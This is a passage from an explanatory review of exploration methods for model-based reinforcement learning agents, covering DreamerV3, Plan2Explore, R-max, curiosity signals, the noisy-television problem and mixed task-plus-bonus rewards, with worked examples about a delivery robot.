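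Lu and colleagues also found that a world model can get the ball in Pong wrong even when its training data shows the ball, because the ordinary image loss gives the ball too little weight. They trained new world models on the same 100,000 Pong steps, with and without an extra loss for the pixels that show the ball, and then trained policies on the images these models generated. With the extra loss, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3 and by 8.6 to 12 points for DIAMOND, TWISTER and Simulus, but stayed at −21 for STORM. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried three weights for the extra loss on each model and chose the best using the same scores they report. For DreamerV3, the other two weights gave −21.

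### When a narrow model is enough

The Pong results are also evidence against trying to make a model accurate everywhere. Four of the five original agents scored at least 17.7 even though their models could not be used to train a new policy. Balloch accepts that overfitting to the current policy's states is tolerable when the agent has one task in an unchanging environment.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also favour models that are accurate only in the states the policy visits. They trained their policies successfully on rollouts of hundreds of steps, compared with 15 for Dreamer, and they attribute this to algorithms that keep the model matched to those states.

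A narrow model becomes a problem when the agent has to do something different, either because the task or environment has changed or because there is a better route outside the familiar area, like the robot's south corridor.

### When the actor forgets and the model does not

An agent's model may still be right about a situation the agent no longer visits, even if the agent now fails there. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks, one after another, with a buffer that kept all past experience. In each of three runs, the agent lost the ability to pass the second task, which required crossing a room divided by walls. Its final scores on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, where 0.6 counted as a pass.

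Nijjer then tested the world model on recordings of that task. He measured how much more reward it predicted at moments of success than at steps without reward. At the end of training, this difference was 99%, 106% and 101% of its value just after the agent learned the task. The model also still detected the end of an episode, and the critic still gave the task's states high values.

To test whether this knowledge was enough to restore the skill, Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the actor in imagination, without any new steps in the environment. Dreamer's usual actor-critic training failed in all three runs. In one, the score reached 0.84, then fell to 0.38. Nijjer also tried *self-imitation*, in which the actor learned to copy the best quarter of its own imagined rollouts, as scored by the reward predictor and critic. This restored the skill in all three runs, with scores of 0.85,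 0.92 and 0.85. When Nijjer added self-imitation throughout training, the agent passed all four tasks in every run, which it had never done with ordinary replay.

The critic's value estimates could distort the scoring. In a short task with deadly lava, 99.7% of rollouts ended within the 15 imagined steps, but the first scoring rule still added the critic's value for states after the end. Between 10% and 38% of the rollouts that the actor copied walked into the lava. Nijjer corrected this by ignoring everything after the predicted end and ranking rollouts that reached a reward above those that only had a high estimated value.

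These results come from experiments in small worlds, with three runs each, and they depend on the replay buffer. In a two-task test without replay, the score on the first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. Even with replay, the latent states drifted as the model kept learning, so an actor has to keep training just to be able to use them.

Nijjer's tests suggest checking the model on old recordings before collecting more data. If its predictions are still accurate, the actor needs more practice in the model. This check doesn't work for places the agent has never been, such as the far end of the south corridor.

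## Choosing where exploration enters and what signal drives it

A forward model takes no actions, so a bonus paid to it would not send the robot to the far end of the south corridor. A designer who wants exploration to improve the model can make a change in three places:

| Where exploration enters | What the designer changes | Effect in the south corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The acting policy's reward | The policy earns a bonus for reaching places that are unfamiliar or hard to predict | The robot goes there and records what it finds |
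| The model's predictions | The model predicts better outcomes than the data support | An ordinary reward-seeking policy goes there to collect the predicted reward |
| The choice of stored data | Training draws some records more often than others | The model learns the entrance better, but nothing about the far end |

### A bonus in the policy's reward

Sutton's agent with the bonus for neglected actions later became known as Dyna-Q+. Sutton and Barto give its rule in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook. If the model predicts a reward r for an action that the agent last tried τ steps ago, planning uses

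$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

instead, where κ is a small constant. The agent adds this bonus only to simulated steps. For an action it has never tried in a state, the model initially predicts no reward and no movement.

Suppose the robot has never turned south at the fork, where going north is worth 0.843. In the model, turning south wastes one step and then leaves the robot free to go north, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth

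$$\kappa\sqrt{\tau} + 0.99 \times 0.843 = \kappa\sqrt{\tau} + 0.835$$

The robot turns south once the bonus exceeds 0.0084. If we ignore the tiny bonuses along the familiar route, that takes about 7,100 steps, or roughly 420 trips, with κ = 0.0001. Making κ ten times larger reduces this to about 71 steps, but the robot also returns to old dead ends more often.

Sutton and Barto add that the agents that missed the shortcut in Sutton's second maze were less likely to step towards it the more they planned with a model that lacked it.

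### Optimism in the model's predictions

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, put the optimism into the model itself. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start, the model predicts that every action in every state pays the largest possible reward, $R_{max}$, and leads to an imaginary state where every action pays $R_{max}$ forever.
2. The agent calculates the best policy for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
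3. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic prediction with the reward and the outcomes it has observed. It then plans again.

The agent never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows. If the best policy in the model mostly stays among familiar actions, it is close to the best policy in reality, because no other policy does better in the model even with exaggerated rewards for unfamiliar actions. Otherwise, the policy has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar action, which the agent then learns about. The number of states and actions is finite, so this learning eventually ends.

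Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent's average reward comes close to the best achievable after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the polynomial is large. With 100 states, a T of 20, a largest reward of 1 and an allowed error ε of 0.1, the proof requires about 5 × 10¹⁴ tries of each action in each state. A practical agent must use far fewer tries and therefore loses the guarantee.

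The algorithm also assumes that the agent recognises every state and knows $R_{max}$ in advance. With camera images, nearly every state would stay unfamiliar. R-max would also predict as much reward for the robot in the basement as in the south corridor.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, added optimism to DreamerV3 without counting states. They start from the trap that keeps the delivery robot going north, which control theorists call the *closed-loop identification problem*. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed choosing the model that maximises

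$$\alpha(t)\,\max_\pi J(\hat{M}, \pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i<t} \log \hat{M}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The first term favours models in which a high return is possible, and the second favours models that fit the data. Predicting a jump from the charging station to the dock would greatly lower the second term because it contradicts thousands of records, whereas predicting that the south corridor leads to the dock contradicts none if the robot has never been in that corridor. The weight α(t) has to shrink to zero so that fit to the data eventually decides which model is chosen, but more slowly than 1/t so that the preference for high-return models lasts long enough for the robot to test them.

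For DreamerV3, Mete and colleagues turned this idea into an additional loss on imagined rollouts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_t A_t \log p_\phi(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}) - \eta \sum_t \text{H}\big[p_\phi(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage. This is the actor's loss with the action's probability replaced by that of the predicted next codes. Imagined transitions that lead to better results than the critic expected become more likely. Mete and colleagues kept α constant at 0.0001, so the conditions of the 1982 proof don't hold. They acknowledge that this choice is probably too simple.

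The mean score on Atari 100k rose from 97% to 153% of human performance, but almost all of the gain came from two games, *Krull* and *Up N Down*. The optimistic agent scored higher on 14 games and lower on 11, and both agents scored 0 on *Freeway*. Even in *Krull*, the average of the middle half of the results fell, so the improvement there came from a few exceptional results.

The games and control tasks with rare rewards are better evidence about exploration. The optimistic agent learned better on two such control tasks, and it had nearly twice DreamerV3's score in *Private Eye* after 40 million samples. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it matched DreamerV3's score with less data. The amount of optimism matters a great deal. With α = 0.1, the agent performed poorly on one of the control tasks.

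This method targets outcomes the critic already values, so it has little to target when the agent has never found a reward. The score of zero in *Freeway* fits that explanation, although the same loss raised another agent, STORM, from 0 to 6.4 there.

### Five signals and their formulas

An agent with an exploration bonus needs a number to pay itself. These are the main candidates:

| Signal | Formula | High when |
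|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ | The policy picks its actions almost at random |
| Prediction error | $\lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$ | The forecast was wrong |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert f_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$ | Several predictors make different forecasts |
| Latent Bayesian surprise | $\text{KL}\big[q(z_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Vert\, p(z_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$ | Seeing the outcome changes the latent description |
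| Novelty count | $1/\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}$ | The agent has rarely reached the state |

Here f is a predictor of the next state, $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast of K predictors, and N is the number of visits.

*Action entropy* is DreamerV3's default exploration signal. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* that an agent with the highest possible entropy acts at random, so a random agent shows how much exploration this signal produces without task reward. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, random actions reached about 15% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while agents using the best curiosity signals reached about 90%.

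*Prediction error*, in its basic form, can be calculated only after the agent acts, because it requires the real next state, whereas *ensemble disagreement* doesn't. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five predictors with different initial weights, each on a different random sample of the data. The predictors' forecasts differ in unfamiliar places but not in familiar ones, where they have all learned the same thing. A Dreamer-style agent can calculate this difference at every imagined step, so its policy can practise a route to an uncertain place before the agent goes there.

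*Curiosity-Critic* describes disagreement as requiring substantially more compute than signals that use a single world model, because the agent has to train and query several models. Putting small predictors on top of one shared latent state takes less compute than using several complete world models.

*Latent Bayesian surprise* measures the divergence between a forecast of the latent state and the encoder's estimate of that state after the outcome. It needs no ensemble, and DreamerV3 already calculates this divergence for its dynamics loss.

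*Novelty counts* have the same problem with camera images as R-max does, unless the agent groups similar images together. A common substitute is *random network distillation* (RND), in which the agent trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is poor for images unlike those it has trained on, so its error works as a rough novelty count.

### The noisy television in numbers

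To see how these signals treat randomness, reduce the television in the robot's lobby to one pixel, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. The best forecast under squared error is 0.5. The forecast then misses by 0.5 every time, and the squared error is

$$(1 - 0.5)^2 = (0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

A robot that earns prediction error as a bonus still gets 0.25 per step after a million visits.

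Suppose five untrained predictors forecast 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their variance is 0.08, so the television offers a bonus at first. With training, all five converge on 0.5 and their disagreement goes to zero. If each predictor learns the average of its own random resample of n observations, the variance is about 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 observations and 0.00025 after 1,000. The south corridor then offers a higher bonus.

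Latent Bayesian surprise depends on what the latent codes contain. If they record the pixel, the forecast gives each value a probability of 0.5 and the encoder then assigns probability 1 to the observed value, so the surprise stays at ln 2 = 0.69 nats at every step. If the codes leave the pixel out, the surprise is zero. Count-based bonuses have a similar weakness, because they depend on what is counted. Counting visits to the lobby soon shrinks the bonus for watching the television, but counting images keeps the bonus high when the whole screen is static, because almost every image is new.

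Pathak and colleagues compared prediction error with disagreement using handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from prediction error stayed higher for the random transition, while the reward from disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In a 3D maze, the two signals did about equally well until the researchers added a television with a remote control, after which disagreement did better.

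Mazzaglia and colleagues added a random number to Mountain Car and an extra action that worked as its remote control. In one version, using the remote froze the car. In the other, the car kept rolling but without power. The table shows the percentage of states that each agent reached, averaged over eight runs:

| Signal | No noise | Remote freezes the car | Car keeps rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
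| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prediction error in learned features | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| RND | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

Disagreement lost much less coverage than prediction error did, but still lost up to a quarter. The five predictors' outputs take time to converge on noise, and until they do, the agent keeps using the remote control. Latent surprise performed strongly, which suggests that the model's codes mostly omitted the random number.

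### One loss for the model and the bonus

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, trained a world model and an exploring policy with the same loss, which the model minimises and the policy maximises. A recurrent network summarises what the agent has seen, and a second one runs several steps ahead with only the actions as input. At each step, the model predicts how an encoder will describe the next image. The loss is

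$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} - \text{sg}\left(\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

where g is the prediction and y is the description from a slowly moving average of the model's own encoder. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. For each new image, the policy earns the sum of the losses from all earlier predictions of that image. Guo and colleagues then set below-average bonuses to zero, so the policy pursues the most surprising things first.

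The policy's reward was the task reward plus a small multiple of this bonus. A version trained on longer sequences beat human players at all ten of the Atari games tested, which are especially hard to explore. BYOL-Explore did well on five of eight 3D tasks where the agent has to use objects in the right order. RND and an agent rewarded for prediction error in learned features got no positive score on most of them.

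These results are evidence for using the bonus, but not for training a policy inside a world model. The policy learned from real steps, unlike Dreamer's actor, and the model supplied only the bonus and a shared encoder.

BYOL-Explore still rewards the agent for prediction error, but its encoder can learn to drop details that don't help it predict the future. This can keep noise from trapping the agent. RND's fixed random network can't learn to drop those details. Guo and colleagues tested both methods in *Montezuma's Revenge* by adding a panel of random blocks that changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The RND agent stopped making progress and kept choosing to do nothing, but the BYOL-Explore agent was unaffected. However, Guo and colleagues say that BYOL-Explore isn't designed for randomness in the dynamics themselves, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous action instead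 of the chosen one.

### Novelty, information gain and control in a grid world

All these signals pay for something unfamiliar or unpredictable. *Empowerment* pays for control:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, maximized over the action probabilities ω. If three actions lead reliably to three different states, empowerment is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. It is zero if a robot is on ice and slides in a random direction whatever it does.

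Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared empowerment with novelty and information gain in grid worlds containing walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Their first agent kept its model in a table. When rewarded for information gain, it discovered the most states but often slid off the ice into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it stayed at the start and never died. The sum of the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than either alone.

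They then gave DreamerV3 the same three exploration rewards. To separate the effects of danger and randomness, they also trained it with only these rewards in four simpler kinds of world, then tested it in new layouts with only task reward.

Mantiuk and colleagues measured novelty by counting how often each combination of latent codes occurred. This failed unexpectedly because a few codes kept changing as the agent moved around, so the agent collected novelty without going anywhere new.

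Information gain worked well in predictable worlds, but in random ones the agent fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. For DreamerV3, Mantiuk and colleagues measured information gain with the same divergence as latent Bayesian surprise, which had been robust to noise on Mountain Car. DreamerV3's codes probably recorded where the walls had moved, because the model has to reconstruct the whole image from them. Its losses also do not penalise the first nat of divergence, so the codes can record a coin flip, which takes 0.69 nats, without penalty.

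Empowerment had the opposite pattern. In predictable worlds, the agent settled in open areas far from walls and lava, but in random ones it kept moving to stay in control. Sums and products of information gain and empowerment generally did as well as the best single signal or better, though combining them helped less than it did for the agent with a table. Adding empowerment might keep the delivery robot away from the television, but empowerment alone could leave it circling in the lobby.

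### Twenty-four signals in one Dreamer agent

Exploration signals are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses a different agent. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) put 24 signals into the same DreamerV3 framework. As in Plan2Explore, an earlier agent, they trained one actor on the exploration signal alone and another on the task reward.

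Stop-gradients kept both the signals and the task reward from changing the world model directly during exploration, so each signal could improve the model only through the data the exploring actor collected. Keller and colleagues also tried three ways of training the latent state: reconstructing the observation (as DreamerV3 does), predicting the encoder's next output, and matching its current output.

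They sorted the signals into three families and ranked each signal on six tests of how useful the resulting world models were. The last column averages the ranks of each family's four best signals, using the type of latent state that worked best for that family. A score of 100 means first place on every test.

| Family | Signals | What they reward | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Error, disagreement, progress or other gaps in a model's knowledge | 83 |
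| Entropy | 4 | States unlike those already visited | 65 |
| Competency | 11 | Control over outcomes, or skills with distinct results | 53 |

Curiosity and entropy both worked best with reconstruction. The comparison somewhat favours the larger families, because they could drop their weak signals while all four entropy signals counted.

Keller and colleagues first tested each world model "zero-shot", with the task actor practising in imagination and no policy collecting real data for the task. On 25 control tasks with sensor readings, 1 million exploration steps were enough for many signals to match an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game where the player gathers resources and crafts tools, the best combination reached only 51% of such an agent's score after 5 million steps, and many entropy and competency signals did no better than random actions.

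Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of Craftax, where many achievements depend on earlier ones. A stone pickaxe, for example, requires the right materials, so an exploring policy that never gathers them gives the model no data on what a pickaxe does. Image input alone doesn't explain the gap, because exploration worked well on a simulated walking robot with camera input.

Simple signals often did at least as well as complex ones. Keller and colleagues measured how much each signal helped an agent adapt to a task, expressed the gain as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on that task, and averaged it over nine settings. The average gain was 19.8% for plain disagreement, against 18.0% and 10.7% for two more complex ensemble methods. It was 17.7% for prediction error on Dreamer's own latent state and 12.8% for a version with specially learned features. The simple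 error signal also did very well in Craftax. But none of these tests added a noisy television, so they don't show whether prediction error is safe to use in a building that has one.

Adding memory did help. *Never Give Up* (NGU) multiplies an RND bonus, which reflects novelty over all of training, by novelty within the current episode. It gained 23.8%, compared with 20.1% for RND alone. Proto-RL, an entropy method that compares new states with a varied set of stored ones, gained 25.8%, although entropy methods as a group ranked below curiosity methods.

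NGU had its clearest success in Craftax. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and replay buffer from the exploration phase, replaced the task actor, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones, and had the agent collect 500,000 steps on the task. It scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

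That saving doesn't count the 5 million steps of exploration. The NGU agent used 5.5 million steps in all, so starting from nothing would have taken fewer steps for a single task. Exploration without a task is worthwhile when several tasks can share the model, or when a step on the task takes far more resources than a step of exploration.

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the new task actor practised in the frozen world model before collecting real data. On the walking robot with camera input, more practice improved both its initial score and its later adaptation. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the initial score but made later adaptation worse. At 500,000 updates, the initial score stopped improving and adaptation was much worse.

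Keller and colleagues suggest that the Craftax model predicts familiar states well but poorly represents the transitions needed for further progress. Longer training in the model then commits the policy to the states the model already predicts well, much as extra planning kept Sutton's agents away from the shortcut. In such an environment, an agent may do better to start collecting real data before its policy has learned all it can from the model.

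## Rewarding exploration through one policy or two

An agent with an exploration bonus can train a single policy on the sum of task reward and bonus, or it can train two policies in a shared world model, a task policy on the task reward and an exploring policy on the bonus. The designer has to decide how much weight to give the bonus relative to the task reward if there is one policy, or which policy acts in the real environment, and for how long, if there are two.

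### One policy and a mixed reward

The single policy's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where w is the weight of the bonus. Dreamer's loop stays the same, except that the actor and critic train on r.

The choice of w can change which route the delivery robot prefers. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that the south corridor ends after five steps, so that looking down it and coming back takes 10 steps. A tour of the basement takes 60. After either detour, the robot delivers through the north corridor. The bonus is 0.2 for each step in the south corridor, 0.1 for each step in the basement and nothing in the north corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model predicts these returns:

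| Route | Task return | Bonus return | Total, w = 0.02 | Total, w = 0.08 | Total, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight north | 0.843 | 0 | **0.843** | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Look south, then north | 0.762 | 1.912 | 0.801 | **0.915** | 1.145 |
| Tour the basement, then north | 0.461 | 4.528 | 0.552 | 0.823 | **1.367** |

With w = 0.02, the robot keeps going north and never corrects its model. With w = 0.08, it walks into the south corridor and finds that the corridor continues. With w = 0.2, it explores the basement first.

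Once the robot knows the south corridor, going straight to the dock through it is worth 0.860. At w = 0.08, touring the basement first and then delivering through the south corridor is worth 0.833, so the robot goes straight to the dock. At w = 0.2, the same trip is worth 1.376, so the robot keeps touring the basement until the bonus there shrinks.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023), a review of such methods, describes this effect as a bias in the task. According to the review, the designer can remove the bias by lowering w over time or by choosing a bonus that falls to zero as the model learns. Ensemble disagreement falls this way, but prediction error does not if there is a television in the lobby. Some agents also estimate the values of the task and the bonus separately and then add them, which keeps the bonus out of the task estimate.

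Bonuses differ in scale, so a weight that works for one doesn't help designers choose a weight for another. One agent described below multiplies its bonus by 10,000, while another multiplies a different bonus by 0.001. Designers usually try several weights and keep the one that works best.

### A fixed weight in Crafter and Minigrid

Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a mixed reward in DreamerV3. Some agents, such as *DreamerV3-XP*, change the replay as well, which makes the effect of the reward harder to isolate. Ferrao and Cunha changed only the reward. Their bonus was

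$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{n(s) + n(c)}$$

where n(s) counts visits to a state and n(c) counts how often the agent has seen the latest change in its surroundings. They chose w from single training runs, which gave 0.001 for the survival game Crafter and 0.0025 for Minigrid, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door.

Over five runs per game, the bonus modestly improved DreamerV3's return in Crafter, but in Minigrid it lowered the return and made the results much more variable. Ferrao and Cunha suggest that the bonus encouraged behaviour that did not fit the Minigrid task.

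The design of the bonus may also have contributed. Ferrao and Cunha reset the visit counts at random times to stop the bonus from vanishing, and they kept w fixed, so nothing removed the bias that Latyshev and Panov describe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of bonus helped the model-free agent IMPALA in Minigrid. Ferrao and Cunha propose starting with a high weight and gradually lowering it, but did not test this.

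In another experiment, they trained one DreamerV3 agent on the bonus alone for a million steps, froze it, and trained a second DreamerV3 agent on the task. They summed the two actors' outputs to choose each action, which multiplies the actors' odds. If the frozen actor favoured south by 20 to 1 and the task actor favoured north by 10 to 1, the robot would go south twice as often as north.

In Minigrid, the combined agent earned almost no reward for its first 200,000 steps on the task, though it later overtook IMPALA. The frozen actor's influence may explain the slow start, but each result comes from a single run. The method also needs two complete world models, which doubles the memory required.

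### Letting the agent adjust the weight

The best weight can change within an episode. Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Enter the Void*, added a planner to Dreamer that adjusts it as the agent moves. The actor generates 256 imagined rollouts, and the planner gives each one the score

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} \big[w E_t + (1-w) R_t\big]$$

where H is the length of the rollout, $R_t$ is the predicted reward and $E_t$ is the entropy of the forward model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many outcomes. The agent follows the rollout with the highest score. One small network chooses w and H, and another sets the probability of replacing the current plan at each step.

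Sundar and colleagues tested the planner in 3D mazes where the agent has to find three boxes. After training, it finished the mazes 50% faster than Dreamer. In the hardest mazes, with a single path between the agent and the boxes, its episodes were 20% shorter. The weight stayed between the two extremes, and a version that made a new plan at every step did worse, so committing to a plan seems to help.

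The agent in these mazes already received task reward for entering new areas and for coming close to a box, although the title refers to scarce reward. The agent could also see a map of where it had been. The results show that the planner improves on Dreamer in this one environment, but they are weak evidence about tasks without these aids.

Sundar and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of entropy as a signal. It is high wherever the environment is random, and it can be low where the model is wrong, because a model trained on only the common outcomes of an action will predict them confidently.

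The planner is also limited because its candidate rollouts come from the actor. If the delivery robot's actor turns south once in 200 visits to the fork, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 256 rollouts turns south. But the actor usually turns back at the next step, so the planner rarely has a full trip down the corridor to choose.

### Two policies in one world model

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, which set the pattern for later agents with a separate exploring policy. After a few random episodes, it repeats four steps:

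1. Train the world model on the replay buffer.
2. Train an ensemble of five small predictors on the same data. Each one predicts the encoder's description of the next image from the current latent state and action.
3. Train the exploring policy and its critic in imagined rollouts, with the predictors' disagreement as the only reward.
4. Run the exploring policy in the real environment and add its experience to the buffer.

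When the designer supplies a task, the agent continues as follows:

5. Label the recorded experience with the task reward and train a reward predictor on it.
6. Train a new task policy and critic on predicted reward, in imagined rollouts from the same world model.
7. Run the task policy. In a zero-shot test, its experience only measures performance. In a *few-shot* test, the agent adds a small number of these episodes to the buffer and keeps training.

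This setup has no weight for balancing the two rewards. Multiplying the whole bonus by a constant doesn't change which route earns the largest bonus, although it can still affect training.

A stop-gradient at the latent state should keep the predictors' loss from training the encoder. Otherwise, the encoder could change its codes to make the predictors agree, and disagreement would no longer measure missing data. Stop-gradients also keep both policies' losses from changing the world model, as in Dreamer.

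The gradient of the reward predictor's loss also has to stop at the latent state to keep the model independent of the task. Keller and colleagues let this gradient through only once the agent starts collecting data for the task.

The two policies can also take turns in the real environment throughout training. The designer then sets the share of data each one collects, much as they would set w. There is less evidence for this arrangement. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) finds that studies of reward-free exploration either measure the exploration itself, test transfer after a separate exploration stage, or rely on mechanisms tied to episodes.

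### Seeking novelty before reaching it

Many exploring agents calculate a novelty bonus after they reach a new place, then make the actions that led there more likely, but the place is less new by the time they return.

Plan2Explore avoids this delay because it calculates disagreement in imagined rollouts. If the robot has seen only the entrance to the south corridor, the model can still imagine several steps further, and the predictors disagree more at each step. The critic passes the expected bonus back to the fork, so the actor learns to turn south before the robot has been further in. As the robot gathers real data from the corridor, the bonus there shrinks, and the policy moves on without first having to collect a lower bonus than expected.

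To test how much this matters, Sekar and colleagues built a version that could plan only one step beyond the recorded states. Both versions used disagreement. After 3.5 million steps of exploration, the task policies trained in the resulting models had these scores:

| Task | Full imagined rollouts | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 9 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 41 |
| Walker, walk | 911 | 539 |
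| Cartpole, swing up | 760 | 701 |

The gap is largest for cheetah and hopper, which must coordinate many movements to reach new states. On cartpole, looking one step ahead is nearly enough.

### How well Plan2Explore's models served new tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with images as input. In the zero-shot test, each exploring agent took 3.5 million steps without task reward, and a new task policy then trained only in imagination. Dreamer took 3.5 million steps with the task reward. The few-shot test covered eight of the tasks. Each exploring agent took 1 million steps of exploration and 150,000 on the task, while Dreamer took 1.15 million on the task.

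| Source of the data | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Exploring policy rewarded for prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average in the zero-shot test and 92% in the few-shot test. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, since Plan2Explore's zero-shot average on the eight few-shot tasks was already 91% of Dreamer's. The clearer benefit of the few-shot stage was that the agent reached this level with a third of the data.

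The scores behind the averages also vary widely by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at hopping, 433 to 337, although Dreamer saw the reward for hopping throughout training. On a four-legged walking task, Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer scored 921. Random actions gave better models than Plan2Explore on four tasks, including all three in which a robotic finger spins or turns an object. In those three, a random policy may already touch the object often enough to train a good model, while rewarding disagreement may send the finger elsewhere.

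Sekar and colleagues also tested four tasks with one body, the cheetah. They trained Dreamer to run forward, then trained new policies in its world model to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. These policies did about as well as ones trained on random data. Plan2Explore's world model worked for all four tasks and did better than Dreamer's on the three new ones.

### Reward-free practice for driving

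Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, applied the same method to CARLA, a driving simulator, with DreamerV3 and eight predictors. The agent explored one town for 500,000 steps without task reward. They then froze the world model and trained a task policy for 10,000 steps, either to follow a lane or to avoid collisions. They compared InDRiVE with agents that explored using other bonuses, and with DreamerV3 agents trained on one task for all 510,000 steps.

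The table gives the percentage of successful drives, averaged over four routes, in the training town and then in a new one:

| Agent | Exploring policy alone | Lane following | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InDRiVE (disagreement) | 75.7 / 73.2 | 97.6 / 93.7 | 96.4 / 94.8 |
| RND | 68.6 / 55.8 | 95.7 / 95.0 | 93.6 / 88.8 |
| Prediction error in learned features | 62.6 / 48.6 | 81.7 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 85.0 |
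| DreamerV3, task reward only | – | 100 / 89.0 | 92.1 / 88.4 |

Khanzada and Kwon call the first result zero-shot, but they use the term differently from Sekar and colleagues, because they ran the exploring policy itself without training a task policy. It's surprising that a policy with no driving reward completed three-quarters of its drives. A likely reason is that during exploration, a crash, a lane violation or leaving the road ended the episode and cut off the bonus. The policy had no information about its route, so the scores measure basic vehicle control more than navigation.

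On lane following, DreamerV3 scored perfectly in the training town but dropped 11 points in the new one, while InDRiVE dropped 4. RND dropped less than a point, so exploring without a task may matter more for this result than which bonus is used. InDRiVE also needed fewer steps for both tasks, 520,000 compared with 1.02 million for the DreamerV3 agents combined.

This doesn't show that the world model alone carried over, because each task policy started as a copy of the exploring policy. Khanzada and Kwon also tested only one new town, with simplified images and no brake.

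### Does a mixed reward narrow the model?

Latyshev and Panov argue that mixing the two rewards ties the world model to the task. A policy that partly pursues one goal collects more data about that goal, so the model needs further training for any other goal. A separate exploring policy collects data that doesn't depend on the goal.

The cheetah and driving experiments fit this argument, but their comparison agents had no bonus. An agent with a mixed reward would probably do better on new tasks than one with only task reward, but it is unclear how much worse it would do than a purely exploring agent.

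A narrower model may also be an advantage when the agent has only one task. In 2021, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues argued in *Learning to Plan Optimistically* that an agent rewarded for uncertainty about the dynamics can collect its data in situations that have nothing to do with its goal.

Their agent, *latent optimistic value exploration* (LOVE), seeks uncertainty about the return instead. It trains five versions of the forward model, reward predictor and critic, with one shared encoder. Its acting policy maximises

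$$\mu_G + \beta\,\sigma_G$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average of the five predicted returns and $\sigma_G$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose two of the robot's five models predict that the south corridor leads to the dock, for a return of 0.860, and three predict a return of 0. The average is 0.344 and the standard deviation is 0.421, so the robot goes south once β exceeds 1.18, when the average plus β times the standard deviation is higher than the 0.843 for going north. If all five models predict that the basement has no route to the dock, the basement's score is zero for every β, no matter how much the models disagree about what is down there.

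Seyde and colleagues start β at 0 and raise it by 0.001 per episode, whereas Ferrao and Cunha suggest lowering the weight over time. A slow rise makes sense for LOVE because its models' early disagreements come mostly from their random starting weights, and $\sigma_G$ shrinks by itself as the agent learns. But the rise can be too slow. In this example, the robot would go south only after about 1,200 episodes.

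LOVE also trains a second policy on $\mu_G$ alone and uses it for evaluation. This policy shares the world model with the acting policy, which still pursues the task, unlike the exploration policy in Plan2Explore.

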